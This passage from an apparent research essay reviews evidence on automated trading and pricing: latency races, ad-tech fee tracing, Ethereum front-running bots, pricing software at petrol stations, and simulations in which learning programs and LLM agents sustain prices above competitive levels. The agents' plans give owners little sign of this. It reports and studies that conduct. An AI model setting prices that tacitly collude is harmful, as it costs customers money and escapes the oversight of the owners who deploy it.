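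Shares in each of the 100 largest companies had an average of 537 races a day, about one a minute, and they made up 22% of trading volume. The winner typically beat the next firm by five to ten millionths of a second. Six firms won 82% of the races. In about 4% of races, the winner's message reached the exchange slightly later than the loser's, but the exchange's computers processed it first. Traders cannot see the arrival times that the researchers used, so neither firm could have discovered this from its own records.

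An average race was worth only about £2, but together they came to around £60 million a year in Britain and, if other countries are similar, about $5 billion a year in the world's stock markets. Market makers cover their losses by charging investors more, roughly 50p on a £10,000 trade. Most savers wouldn't notice that, but it adds up for a pension fund.

Aquilina and colleagues also explained what causes the races and what would reduce them. Exchanges process orders one at a time, so traders can make money by being a millionth of a second faster. If an exchange collected orders for a short period and then matched them together, traders would gain much less from speed. The researchers estimate, from a calculation rather than a trial, that this would cut trading costs by 17%. The trades took place in 2015, but the working paper explaining them did not appear until 2021.

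The races have since become faster. Mosaic, a trading firm, alleges that some of its rivals on the German exchange Eurex send part of an order before they know whether they will want it, gaining 3.2 billionths of a second. Mosaic tried the tactic itself over ten sessions in 2024 and says its share of first places rose from 7% to 28%, according to Global Trading's *Eurex denies getting swamped by “corrupted” messages as HFT dispute escalates*. Eurex disputes Mosaic's claims and says this kind of tactic does not break its rules. If Mosaic's figures are right, it found out why it had been losing by changing one thing and trading again, and could not have found this out from public data.

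### Where an advertiser's money goes

Every message in a London race passed through one exchange, which kept a copy. Records are much harder to assemble when a transaction passes through a chain of companies. This often happens with routing, which is choosing the path an order, payment or parcel takes to its destination. Brokers use software to route share orders, and advertisers use it to route much of the money they spend online.

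When someone opens a news site, the publisher's software may offer an empty advertising space to several supply-side platforms, companies that sell space for publishers. These platforms send a description of the page and whatever they know about the reader to demand-side platforms, which buy for advertisers and bid based on each advertiser's budget, target audience and maximum price. The auction finishes before the page has loaded. The advertiser's money usually goes through an agency, a demand-side platform and a supply-side platform, each of which can take a fee, before it reaches the publisher. Nobody at the advertiser approves the individual purchase or chooses the path the money takes.

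In 2020 the accountancy firm PwC tried to trace advertisers' spending for ISBA, the trade body for British advertisers. Its auditors gathered data from 15 large advertisers, 12 publishers and the companies between them. Out of 267 million ad views, they could match only 31 million, or 12%, from the advertiser to the publisher. Of every £100 spent on those matched views, publishers received £51, identifiable fees took about £34, and the auditors could not say where the other £15 had gone.

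The missing money could have gone to undisclosed fees, currency conversion, or the resale of ad space between platforms, so it was not proof of theft. The auditors could not distinguish these possibilities because the companies stored their records in different formats, and contracts often gave the advertiser no right to see them. The audit covered well-known brands buying space from reputable publishers, so spending in the rest of the market may have been harder to trace.

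When PwC repeated the audit for a report published in 2023, it could match far more of the ad views, and the untraceable share of spending had fallen to about 3%. Publishers now received about £65 of every £100. The two audits covered different companies and different ads, so part of the change may come from the sample rather than from missing money going back to publishers.

Advertisers, agencies, publishers and technology companies had agreed on a standard list of data to keep and a standard letter giving auditors permission to see it. These changes let auditors trace money that had seemed lost, even though the bidding programs were no simpler than before. The auditors traced only payments, so an advertiser who knows that a supply-side platform kept 8p of a pound may still not know why the software bid to show an ad to a particular reader, or whether the ad persuaded anyone to buy anything.

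### A market in full view

Public blockchains come closest to a market with perfect records. On Ethereum, one of the largest, anyone can read every completed transaction. People often trade there through decentralised exchanges, programs that hold a pool of two currencies and set the price by a published formula. Anyone can read these programs too.

In a common design, the product of the amounts of the two currencies in the pool must stay the same after every trade. If a pool holds 100 tokens and $100,000 and charges no fees, a customer who pays in $10,000 receives about 9.09 tokens. The pool then holds about 90.91 tokens and $110,000, and the product is still 10 million.

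Transactions usually wait in public before someone adds them to the blockchain, so a bot can see this purchase coming. The bot pays a fee to have its own $10,000 purchase go through first and gets the 9.09 tokens the customer would have received. The customer's $10,000 now buys only 7.58. The bot then sells its tokens back to the pool for $11,803, a profit of $1,803 before fees, at the customer's expense. Customers can protect themselves by setting a minimum number of tokens they will accept, but if they set it too high, their trade may fail.

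The customer's record shows only a completed purchase at a poor price. To see what happened, someone has to find the bot's trades on either side of it and know what they mean. *Flash Boys 2.0* (2019), by Philip Daian and colleagues, did much to explain this kind of trading. It showed that bots were competing in "priority gas auctions", repeatedly raising the fees they offered for an earlier place in the queue. It also introduced the term "miner extractable value" for the profit available to whoever controls the order of transactions. Miners chose that order on Ethereum at the time, but operators called validators have since replaced them. If this profit grew large enough, miners might find it worthwhile to rewrite the blockchain's recent history to claim it.

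Even the blockchain's permanent record was incomplete. A bot raised its bid by replacing its earlier transaction, and the blockchain kept only the version that went through, so Daian and his colleagues ran their own computers on the network to record bids as they arrived. The order book in London had similarly left out the losers.

Many bots later stopped bidding in public and began sending transactions privately to miners, mostly through a service called Flashbots. *A Flash(bot) in the Pan* (2022) found that more than 80% of the bots' profit-taking on Ethereum went through Flashbots and about 13% through other private channels. The completed trades still appear on the blockchain, but outsiders can no longer watch the competition that determined their order.

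Anyone can run a blockchain's transactions again without the bot, which investigators of the 2010 crash could not do with the trades they studied. In the example, this would show that the customer lost 1.51 tokens. But a rerun leaves out how other bots would have responded, and one of them would probably have taken the missing bot's place. The blockchain also doesn't show who ran the bots, as with the wallets used for agents' payments.

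### When records are enough

Researchers could not fully understand these markets from public data alone. In London, a regulator had to demand the failed messages, and advertisers had to negotiate for access to platforms' files. Daian and his colleagues had to collect Ethereum's discarded bids while the auctions were running, because nobody could have recovered them later. Specialists then needed months or years to interpret the data.

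Each share had hundreds of races a day, which also helped researchers learn how the races work without knowing why any particular firm acted as it did. They can learn much less this way about a single crash, or about a program whose behaviour changes as it learns.

These records therefore count against the claim that people cannot explain what large numbers of trading programs do together. They are weaker evidence that people will still be able to explain it in future, because the firms in these studies mostly wanted simple things, such as a cheap share or an early place in a queue. Stock exchanges and blockchains also keep unusually good records, whereas nobody keeps a public list of the customers who saw the prices at a shop or petrol station and went elsewhere.

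## Field studies of pricing software

German petrol stations must report every price change within a minute to a public database, which the government set up in 2013 to help drivers find cheap fuel. Economists can use it to see what each station charged and when, but not how the station chose its price. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) used these prices to study what happened after vendors began selling AI pricing software to German stations in 2017.

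Margins, the gap between the pump price and the wholesale price, rose at German stations that adopted the software, but only if they had a competitor. Where two or three stations competed, margins rose only if all of them had adopted it. Economists call a price supracompetitive if it is higher than independent competition would produce, and they call it algorithmic collusion when pricing programs reach such prices without being designed to collude. The German study is probably the best evidence that algorithmic collusion happens outside simulations.

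### Finding the adopters

Vendors keep their customer lists private, so the researchers had to infer which stations had bought the software. They looked for the week in which each station's pricing changed most abruptly. For example, a station might change its price four times a day until June and nine times a day afterwards. For each week, a statistical test measures how much better the data fit two averages, one from before that week and one from after, than a single average. The week with the biggest improvement is the most likely date of the change.

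In a summary of the study, two of the researchers, Clark and Ershov (2023), write that they applied this test to four aspects of each station's pricing: how often it changed its price, how fast it responded to competitors, and how strongly it reacted to crude oil prices and to local weather. A station counted as an adopter if at least two of these changed within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations met this criterion, most of them in the summer of 2017, when vendors were promoting the software in Germany.

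The number of stations counted as adopters depends on which habits the researchers choose. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) used three habits in a draft, classified about 30% of stations as adopters, and found that adoption raised margins by 9%. The later figure is about 15%.

Adopters may also differ from other stations, since an ambitious manager might both buy the software and improve the business in other ways. The researchers therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted, because headquarters often help to pay for new technology. This method works only if the brand's decision affects margins through the software alone. If a headquarters had changed its whole pricing policy that summer, the results could look much the same.

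### Stations with and without competitors

Comparing stations with and without competitors helps with this problem. If headquarters had simply told stations to charge more, or if the software were merely better at reading customers, margins should also have risen at stations that were alone in their postcode. Ulrik Blichfeldt, chief executive of the Danish vendor a2i Systems, gave the second explanation in The Wall Street Journal's *Artificial intelligence is micro adjusting gasoline prices to capture daily margin*, saying that his software was "making margin on people who don't care" and charging less when price-sensitive drivers were about. But lone stations also have customers who don't care about price, and their margins did not rise.

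According to Clark and Ershov, margins rose by almost 40% in markets where every station adopted the software, compared with markets where none did. For a 2024 webinar at MSI, a marketing research institute, Ershov gave the figure as 30%. According to the 2021 draft, pump prices rose by 4 cents a litre where two competitors both adopted the software, or €2 on a 50-litre tank.

After two competing stations had both adopted pricing software, each was more likely to respond to the other's price cut by immediately cutting its own price, but no more likely to follow a price rise. Quick matching can hurt drivers because it removes the reason to cut prices. A manager or program that has had its cuts matched a few times will stop making them. Suppose a station earns 8 cents a litre on 1,000 litres a day, or €80. If it cuts its price by 2 cents and sells another 500 litres over a 14-hour day, it earns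 €90. If the competitor matches the cut after an hour, the station sells only about 36 extra litres and earns €62.

*Pricing Algorithms* (Friberg, 2025) identified exactly which Swedish stations used which software and when. Margins were somewhat lower on average at the stations that used AI. The Swedish study has better evidence than the German one about which stations adopted the software, but it does not contradict the German result, because only a handful of Swedish stations used AI and few of them can have competed mainly with one another.

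### A year's delay

In the 2021 draft, margins began to rise about a year after all the stations in a market had adopted the software. Assad and colleagues took this delay as a sign that the programs had gradually learned not to undercut one another. A programmer could also easily have written a price-matching rule, but then margins should have risen sooner. Earlier studies found that such a rule raised average prices very quickly after Shell promised its German loyalty-card holders in 2015 that it would match the lowest price among the ten nearest stations.

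The delay has other possible explanations. Vendors may have changed the software during the year, or station owners may have overruled it less often as they came to trust it. People can also gradually learn to coordinate prices. In Melbourne, large petrol retailers that shared prices through a private platform raised market margins by about 30% over seven years, according to UNSW BusinessThink's *How petrol retailers coordinate prices to increase profits*.

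The change also happened too fast to fit the learning explanation easily. In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, Frick (2026) points out that the best-known simulated pricing agents needed about a million rounds to learn, which would take more than a century at the German rate of roughly one price change an hour. Commercial programs might learn much faster because they start with years of past prices and sales, but outsiders cannot check this without access to the programs.

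a2i has published a description of its method, which adapts a model of children playing in a playground. The program collects prices, sales, traffic and weather, uses a neural network to predict the results of different prices, and then sets one. The draft explains why the details matter. In theory, a program that only learns from competitors' past prices and picks what is best for the moment cannot arrive at collusion, whereas one that experiments and values future profits can. a2i's description sounds more like the first, though it is too vague to be sure. Even the identity of the software is in doubt. Harrington (2024) writes that a2i's product was widely adopted in Germany, but a2i told Assad and colleagues that it had never been active there.

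### Online sellers who reset their prices

The programs that sellers use on online marketplaces are much easier to understand. Most follow a simple undercutting rule with a minimum price, like the kettle seller's. *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion* (Musolff, 2025) found that sellers who started using repricing software cut their prices by about 17% and that market prices fell by almost 10%.

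Repricing companies then offered a way out of the price war. Suppose two sellers of the same running shoe undercut each other from $40 down to $30. One seller's program is set to return to $40 when its price reaches $30. The other's, which always charges ten cents less than its competitor, rises to $39.90, and the two slowly undercut each other again. Customers now pay about $35 on average instead of $30. Musolff found that such "resetting" strategies eventually raised prices by 11.4% in markets with fewer than six serious competitors.

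The companies designed this strategy to encourage competitors to raise their prices, so the programs did not have to learn it. A seller who selects it can explain why the price jumped overnight. Musolff's model predicts that if such strategies spread, average prices could reach the level a monopolist would charge, but the strategies were still fairly rare in the data.

### When one seller is faster

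The economists Zach Brown and Alexander MacKay built a model in which sellers compete by choosing pricing algorithms. They showed that this kind of competition can raise prices without collusion, partly because some sellers can react faster than others.

In a simplified example, two online chemists sell similar painkillers and have no costs. Each sells 12 − 2 × its own price + its competitor's price, in thousands of packets a week. If they set prices at the same time, each does best by charging (12 + the competitor's price)/4, so both charge $4. If one instead updates its price every hour and the other once a week, the slow chemist knows that the fast one will respond to whatever price it sets, so it gains less from a low price. It does best by charging $4.29, and the fast chemist responds with $4.07. Both earn more than before and their customers pay more, even though neither program has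 learned anything or punished the other.

*Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response* (2022) argues that policymakers have focused too narrowly on collusion, because a single firm with better software can start raising prices. If so, high prices among automated sellers don't prove that their programs are coordinating.

### Landlords and batteries with the same adviser

Competing firms may also use pricing software from the same company. In 2024 the US Department of Justice sued RealPage, a Texas company whose software recommends rents to landlords. According to a news story reposted by Consumer Watchdog, the department alleged that RealPage collected private data from competing landlords and made it difficult for property managers to depart from its recommendations. A company in this position can raise rents without any of its programs learning to collude, because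 it has data on what its other clients charge and can expect them to follow its recommendations.

Higher rents may also have an innocent explanation, because landlords who used to guess may have charged too little when demand was strong, and better software would correct that. Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim collected records of which American landlords had adopted pricing software and found support for both explanations. Adopters raised rents more in booms than other landlords did, but also cut them more in slumps. However, in the researchers' test, rents fitted a model in which landlords maximised the joint profit of everyone with the same software better than one in which each maximised its own.

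In *Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition*, Eschenbaum (2026) ran a similar test on the large batteries that store and sell electricity in Australia. Two products, Tesla Autobidder and Fluence Mosaic, operate two-thirds of the battery capacity whose software provider is known. Their customers set broad goals, such as how much risk to accept, and the software calculates and submits the bids.

Australia publishes the bids, so Eschenbaum could calculate what would have happened if a battery had offered more power. Suppose the extra sale would have earned the owner $500 but lowered the market price and cost the owners of other batteries on the same software $700. An independent owner should have made the sale, but a single company that owned all the batteries would have held back to avoid a net loss of $200. In the evening peak, the batteries behaved almost exactly as if one company owned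 them where one provider ran more than about 30% of the battery capacity close to the market price, and independently below that share.

Eschenbaum also repeated the calculation with 500 matched groups of batteries that used other providers' software, and none explained the bids as well. Consumers lost about $5.5 million a year, a small sum for a national electricity market, though the number of batteries is growing quickly. The test is strong evidence that the software set each battery's bids to protect the other batteries' profits, but it does not show why. A designer could have intended this, or the software might forecast how its whole fleet affects the price and hold back as a side effect.

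### Agreement and parallel conduct

Competition law in most countries forbids firms to agree on prices, but allows them to watch one another and independently charge the same high price. Two bakers break the law if they meet to fix the price of bread, but not if each stops cutting prices after noticing that the other always matches a cut. Economists call the second case tacit collusion, and it costs customers as much as an illegal agreement would.

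The law draws the line there for practical reasons. A judge can order the bakers to stop meeting, but can hardly order them to ignore a price in a shop window. It is also hard to tell whether collusion caused a high price. Clark and Ershov conclude that a firm that independently adopts pricing software would not break the law in most jurisdictions, even if margins rise as they did in Germany.

The CMA's *AI and collusion* (March 2026) describes four ways that firms' use of software can reduce competition. Firms may agree to collude and use software to carry out the agreement, as two online poster sellers did in a 2016 British case. They may share confidential information through a common provider, which can also be illegal. Their programs may react so predictably to one another that prices stay high, or may learn to coordinate without anyone intending it. The last two are hard to address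 under British law, which prohibits agreements and "concerted practices" between firms, because they may involve neither. However, the CMA can also open a market investigation and order remedies without showing that the firms had reached an understanding.

RealPage was easier to pursue because its software used competitors' private data. Under a settlement announced in November 2025, it agreed to stop using competitors' confidential information to set current rents, to train its models on such information only if it was at least a year old, and to accept a court-appointed monitor. It admitted no wrongdoing. A California law in force since January 2026 covers pricing algorithms that two or more firms use and that draw on competitors' data. It prohibits using them as part of an agreement to restrain trade, makes such agreements easier to allege in court, and forbids pressuring another firm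 to accept the recommended price. Neither the settlement nor the law would clearly apply to two petrol stations whose separate programs had learned from public prices not to undercut each other.

Clark and Ershov suggest that authorities could test the software itself. When people collude tacitly, their pricing rules exist only in their heads, but an inspector can feed a program a hypothetical price cut and see how it responds. It is hard to decide which responses to forbid, since matching a competitor's price cut might be a way to punish the competitor or just a way to keep customers.

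### Who knew why margins rose

Station owners probably know much less about why their pricing works than the Amazon seller who picks a resetting strategy and knows why it works. One vendor cited in the 2021 draft says that 80–90% of station owners leave the software's default settings alone, and an owner whose margin went up could easily believe Blichfeldt's account of customers who don't care. The owner would have had to compare hundreds of markets, as the economists did, to discover that the competitor's software mattered. Battery owners have even less chance of working out why their software rejected a profitable sale.

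So in at least one respect, outsiders understood the German market better than many of the firms in it. They could say that margins would not have risen if only one of two competitors had adopted the software. They could not say whether the programs had learned this behaviour or been designed to behave this way, which a regulator would need to know before deciding whether to change the code, the training or the data. The vendors could help settle this by running old versions of their programs against a simulated competitor. Matching price cuts from the first day would suggest design, while learning would be more likely if a program began to do so only after months of sales.

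These studies support the claim that firms can profit from software whose combined effects they do not understand. The extra margin went to the owners of stations, flats and batteries, so the studies do not support the idea that the software ends up with the money. They also do not show that people have lost the power to correct such markets. If the 30% threshold in Australia holds up, a regulator could limit each provider's share without knowing how any of the software works. But economists found these effects by comparing the prices of many competing sellers, which would have been much harder if each customer had received a private offer.

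## Pricing experiments with learning algorithms and language models

Economists who suspect that pricing programs have learned not to undercut one another can rarely check, because firms keep the programs private. Instead, they can simulate a small market, let learning programs set the prices and record everything that happens. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) reported the best-known experiment of this kind in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. They found that two programs that were not told to collude and could not communicate ended up charging far more than competing sellers would. Researchers have since put LLMs in the same market and also found high prices, although some differences between the sellers lower them.

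### Two sellers and a table of values

The programs use Q-learning. Each keeps a table that estimates the long-run value of charging each price, given the two sellers' last prices. After each period, a program moves the entry for the price it just charged 15% of the way towards the profit it earned plus 0.95 times the highest value in the table for the new pair of prices.

Suppose both sellers charge 1.78 and earn 0.32 each per period. If that continued forever, it would be worth 0.32 / (1 − 0.95) = 6.40. One program's table lists a value of 6.50 for cutting the price to 1.58, so the program makes the cut. It earns 0.35, but the competitor responds with a low price, and the best value available after that is only 6.00. The program revises the entry for the cut to 0.85 × 6.50 + 0.15 × (0.35 + 0.95 × 6.00) = 6.43. A second cut with the same result lowers the entry below 6.40, and the program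 goes back to charging 1.78.

The program sometimes picks a price at random, because if it always picked the price with the highest value, it might never discover a better one. In the researchers' main example, it picks at random almost always at the start, 67% of the time after 100,000 periods, and 2% of the time after a million.

Each unit costs the sellers 1, and their products are similar but not identical. Seller 1's share of the customers is

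e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / [e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1]

where *p₁* and *p₂* are the two prices and the final 1 stands for buying nothing. If each seller charges whatever earns it most given the other's price, both charge about 1.47 and earn 0.2229. A monopolist who owned both would charge about 1.92 and earn 0.3375 on each product. The programs choose among 15 prices between 1.43 and 1.97.

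Calvano and colleagues measure the result with a profit-gain index, which is 0 at the competitive profit and 1 at the monopoly profit. For sellers earning 0.32 each, it is

(0.32 − 0.2229) / (0.3375 − 0.2229) = 0.0971 / 0.1146 ≈ 0.85

This was the average over 1,000 runs of the main example. When the researchers varied how fast the programs learned and how long they experimented, the average gain stayed between 70% and 90%. It was 64% with three sellers and 56% with four.

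### The forced price cut

High prices could mean that the programs had learned badly. To test this, Calvano and colleagues waited until both programs had settled, forced one to cut its price for a single period, and then let both follow their tables again. Where both had been charging 1.78, the competitor responded by cutting its price to about 1.54. Prices usually returned to their old level within five to seven periods. In more than 95% of cases, the seller that was forced to cut its price earned less overall than if it had left the price alone.

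The researchers concluded that the programs had learned to punish price cuts, which is how economists think human cartels hold together. They also found that programs that could not remember past prices, and so could not punish cuts, charged close to the competitive price. When the weight on future profit fell from 0.95 to 0.35, the profit gain dropped to 16%. After a small forced price cut, both programs cut their prices further before raising them again, which is hard to explain if prices were just drifting back to a resting point.

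### Punishment or too little experimenting

Other researchers doubted that the experiment showed collusion that could happen in practice. One reason was slow learning, which was already a puzzle at the German petrol stations. With typical settings, the programs needed 850,000 periods to settle. They also discounted future profit so heavily that a profit 100 periods away counted for less than 1% of the same profit today, so a firm with those preferences would never wait for the high prices to arrive. Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, raised the objection about speed and added that strategies without punishment can produce the same pattern of falling and recovering prices.

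The later journal version of *Artificial Collusion* objects that both competitors have to use the same algorithm with the same settings and start at the same time, even though the first alternative pricing rule the researchers tried did better. Firms would probably have to agree to do this, which would make them an ordinary cartel.

Calvano and colleagues had anticipated part of this, noting that profits start to rise long before the programs settle and that firms could train programs privately before using them. But the profit gain fell from 85% to about 20% when trained programs faced ones they had not trained against. The gain then recovered much of that loss in less than a tenth of the original training time.

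Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin suggested, as den Boer and colleagues summarise, that the programs may instead have experimented too little. Suppose a program tries a low price a few times early on, while its competitor is still choosing at random, and earns little by chance. If it then stops experimenting, it will never learn that the low price would now earn it more. It keeps its price high because of a bad estimate, although this looks like restraint. In support of this view, the survey *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) reports that Q-learning programs do not collude at all if they keep choosing enough random prices. The survey also found little evidence that firms use Q-learning to set prices.

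The most thorough test so far supports the sceptics. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) trained 1,024 pairs of programs and then stopped their learning. They repeated the forced price cut and confirmed that it lost money in 92% of pairs. When they instead forced one seller to *raise* its price, the competitor lowered its own in 960 pairs, much as it had after a cut. In nine out of ten pairs, prices ended up in the same place from every possible starting point, so their return after a cut is weak evidence of what caused it.

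The researchers also calculated the best response to each program's complete table. A seller that planned a whole series of prices, instead of cutting once and going back, could have earned 17.5% more on average. The programs missed this profit because they had never tried the prices that would have earned it. The researchers trained five pairs for longer, following the original procedure more closely, and the missed profit was still 10.4%.

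I find this account convincing for these particular programs, but it may not hold for others. Frick used a newer algorithm that can set any price and reports that its successful runs do show rewards and punishments.

People with full access to two simple pricing programs could explain them, but slowly. Economists could read every number in both programs' tables and rerun the market as often as they liked, which no investigator of the 2010 Flash Crash could do, yet they disagreed for six years about why the prices were high. They did learn what would lower prices, such as more experimenting, a new competitor or a shorter memory, and that is a better explanation than anyone has for the crash.

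### Sellers that ignore their competitors

A program may also charge too much because it ignores its competitors. Many sellers would find this convenient, since their own prices and sales are easier to collect than anyone else's. *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (Wu and Zeevi, 2026) examines what happens when such sellers estimate demand from their own records.

In one simulated market, each seller sells 2.5 − its own price + 0.4 × the competitor's price, and neither has any costs. Sellers that compete using this formula both charge about 1.56, while a monopolist would charge about 2.08. If the two sellers' prices happen to rise and fall together, a seller that raises its price by 1 loses 1 sale because of its own increase but gains 0.4 because of the competitor's. A seller that attributes the net loss of 0.6 to its own price alone underestimates how much customers care about price.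 Both sellers then charge the monopoly price of about 2.08, although neither has punished the other or tracked the other's price.

Random experiments correct this mistake because they make one seller's price move independently of the other's. Wu and Zeevi proved that prices reach the competitive level if the sellers never reduce their experimenting. If the sellers gradually stop experimenting, prices can settle almost anywhere. Three runs with identical settings ended near the competitive price, near the monopoly price and between the two. An owner who saw only one run would not know that the other outcomes were possible.

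Sellers don't reliably gain from this. A seller that takes its competitors' prices into account earns more than one that ignores them, so the market should become competitive if firms can tell which software earns more and choose it.

### Language models in the same market

The objection about speed does not apply to LLMs, which can set a sensible price without first training in the market. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024, last revised March 2026), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer put two copies of GPT-4 in the market that Calvano and colleagues had built. In each of 300 periods, each copy received its unit cost, up to 100 periods of past prices and its own results, the notes it had written in the previous period, and instructions to maximise long-run profit. The copies could not communicate, and the instructions did not mention collusion or reveal that the competitor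 was a program.

The researchers compared two versions of the instructions that differed in only a few lines. The profit version repeated that the agent should not "take actions which undermine profitability". The volume version stated that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". The researchers ran each version 21 times.

Both versions led to prices above the competitive 1.47. Agents with the volume version averaged about 1.69. Those with the profit version charged substantially more, sometimes more than a monopolist would, and earned close to the monopoly profit. When the researchers asked agents with the profit version whether a lower price than the competitor's usually sells more, the agents consistently said yes, so they did not charge more because they lacked the fact in the volume version.

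In theory, sellers who care less about the future should collude less, because they worry less about a later price war. To test this, the researchers added a statement to the volume version that profit received sooner is always better than profit received later. The average price stayed at about 1.69, but the agents' notes were 1.7 times as likely to discuss price wars. The researchers speculate that mentioning the future, even to play it down, made the model focus on it.

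The problem persists with newer models. In February 2026 the researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 and the profit version. The average price was 1.79 and the profit gain was 43%. This gain was about half of what Q-learning achieved, but the LLMs reached it within 300 periods.

### What the agents wrote about price wars

Unlike a table of numbers, the notes seem to contain a reason in plain English. Fish and colleagues collected 88,419 sentences from the plans in the main experiment. Only 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. More of these sentences came from the profit version, which also had higher prices.

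The reasons an agent writes down may not affect the price it chooses, so the researchers tested whether they do. They returned a run to an earlier period, replaced the agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, erased its other notes and let it choose a price again. Over 3,024 trials, the price was 0.039 higher on average than in the original run. Sentences about undercutting lowered it by 0.038. The plans therefore do affect prices, but a change of about 0.04 is small compared with the 0.45 gap between the competitive and monopoly prices. Something else must explain most of the high prices, perhaps a general caution that the agents seldom put into words.

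The agents also faced little retaliation for cutting prices. Under the profit version, a competitor's price cut of 0.10 was followed on average by a cut of about 0.01 in the next period, and under the volume version by 0.002. These averages come from ordinary play and might miss a stronger reaction to a large, sudden cut. If they are typical, though, the LLMs resemble the Q-learning programs of Lopes de Moraes and De Losso: prices stayed high partly because no seller learned how weakly its rivals would respond to a cut.

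### Unequal sellers

These experiments mostly used identical sellers, but real competitors differ. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) introduced differences between sellers one at a time, using the open-source model DeepSeek-R1. They made agents patient or impatient by instructing them to maximise profit over longer or shorter periods.

| Sellers | Price above competitive level |
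|---|---|
| Two patient LLM agents | 22% |
| One patient, one impatient | 10% |
| One with more market data than the other | 7% |
| A patient LLM agent and a Q-learning program that is still learning | 8% |
| A patient LLM agent and a Q-learning program that has stopped learning | 2% |
| A larger and a smaller version of the model | 21% |
| Three patient LLM agents | 36% |
| Four patient LLM agents | 11% |
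| Five patient LLM agents | 3% |

Patient sellers should be more willing to keep prices high. Suppose each of two sellers earns 10 per period while both charge a high price. A seller that undercuts earns 14 once, but from then on both compete and each earns 6. If a seller values each period's profit at 90% of the previous one's, keeping the high price is worth 100 and undercutting is worth 68. At 30%, keeping the price is worth 14.3 and undercutting 16.6. The impatient seller therefore undercuts, and a patient competitor that expects this has little reason to keep its own price high.

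When sellers have unequal data, one that can't see its competitor's past prices may be unable to tell a secret price cut from a week of weak demand, so it can't reliably respond to price cuts.

Two results from Keppo and colleagues show that variety among pricing programs does not always protect customers, although they conclude that it does. A larger and a smaller model colluded almost as well as two equal ones, and three sellers charged higher prices than two did. The effect of patience is also inconsistent. Instructions to maximise profit over a short period lowered prices in this experiment, whereas the request to prefer earlier profit made no difference to GPT-4.

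In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) tested model variety more directly, with four sellers and cheap models from four companies. When all four sellers used the same model, they made 79% of the possible profit gain with Claude, 72% with Gemini and 24% with DeepSeek. They made none with GPT, because its prices drifted so high that customers stopped buying.

Mixing the models did not lower profits in general. Markets with Gemini were more collusive than the single-model results suggested, because Gemini started with the highest price and kept it high. Markets with Claude were less collusive, because Claude cut its price when its competitors did. When each model ran one seller, the profit gain was lower than the single-model average. Two GPT sellers were enough to keep prices from settling in any market.

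In mixed markets, DeepSeek earned the most, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT. Gemini's owner would not have gained much from the high prices, because the other sellers charged a few cents less and Gemini responded to only about one in five new undercuts once prices had settled. An authority that punished the seller whose program raised the price would therefore miss the sellers that profited most.

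The same model with similar instructions can behave differently depending on the software around it. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) studied sellers of identical goods whose customers all buy from the cheapest. Agents that saw the full price history and chose one price each period could keep prices high. Other agents received a summary of their own profits and, every 25 periods, gave a set of probabilities that ordinary software used to draw the prices. These agents moved towards the competitive price when they played against each other. An engineer might choose the second arrangement just to save money on calls to the model, without expecting it to change how the agents compete.

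### Two sellers with one model

Competitors may also buy the same model from the same company, so neither has to predict what the other will do. *LLM Collusion* (Cao and Hu, 2026) analyses this case mathematically. It assumes the model has some built-in preference for high prices, which its answers follow more or less closely. The company periodically retrains the model, which changes the preference. If the answers follow the preference loosely, prices always become competitive in the long run. If they follow it closely enough, prices can stay either competitive or high, depending on the model's initial preference.

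An invented example with the same profits as before helps explain this. A seller that charges the high price while the other undercuts it earns 2. In each period, the shared model is equally likely to lean towards the high or the low price, and each seller's copy follows that lean 95% of the time. A seller advised to charge the high price will therefore find its competitor charging it too in about 90% of cases. High prices then earn 9.2 on average and low prices 6.8, so training on past results would favour high prices. If the copies follow the lean only 60% of the time, sellers often receive different advice, and high prices earn 6.2 on average while low prices earn 9.8.

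A firm could cause this correlated behaviour by sensibly asking for software that gives the same answer to the same question, as businesses usually do. Cao and Hu show that configuring a model for such consistency can make high prices last. Retraining the model less often saves computing costs, but it also makes high prices more likely to last if the model already tends towards them. So far this is a theory about two sellers, but the landlords who used RealPage's software and the Australian battery owners with a common provider were in a similar position.

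### What an owner could have foreseen

Suppose a shopkeeper gives GPT-4 the profit version of the instructions, which asks for profit and doesn't mention competitors, and checks its work conscientiously. If she asks the model whether it will lead her to collude, the answer will probably reassure her. When Fish and colleagues put that question to ChatGPT in October 2024, it replied that it wouldn't help with collusion. She then reads every plan her agent writes over 300 periods. Based on the experiment's average, she would read about 1,050 sentences, and about three would mention a price war. Most of those would advise against starting one, which sounds like ordinary business sense.

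The shopkeeper also has no way of knowing that her price is too high. The researchers know that the competitive price is 1.47 because they wrote the rule that customers follow. She would have to estimate it from her sales, and the example from Wu and Zeevi shows how wrong that estimate can be when a competitor's prices move with her own.

The shop owner could have learned more from an experiment than from reading. If she had let her agent set prices against a copy of itself, she would probably have seen both prices stay high. But the result would apply to her street only if the shop opposite used a similar agent, and she doesn't know that shop's model, instructions or data. Owners can't make up for this by knowing their own agents better, since Keppo and colleagues point out that firms understand how these models work no better than researchers do.

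An owner who knows of this research could foresee that her agent might charge too much, but not by how much or which seller would gain. The research supports the claim that the joint behaviour of many agents can be hard to explain even when each agent's instructions are innocent and readable. It gives weaker support to the claim that nobody could explain that behaviour, because the researchers could restart a market from any period, change one sentence and see what happened.

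Researchers ran these experiments in very simple markets, where customers followed a fixed formula, costs never changed and new sellers rarely appeared. When Calvano and colleagues let one seller enter and leave at random, the profit gain fell below 60%, and in many cases undercutting became profitable. Experiments like these can identify causes to look for at a petrol station or an online shop, but they can't show how often those causes raise the prices people pay.

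## Simulated financial markets with AI traders

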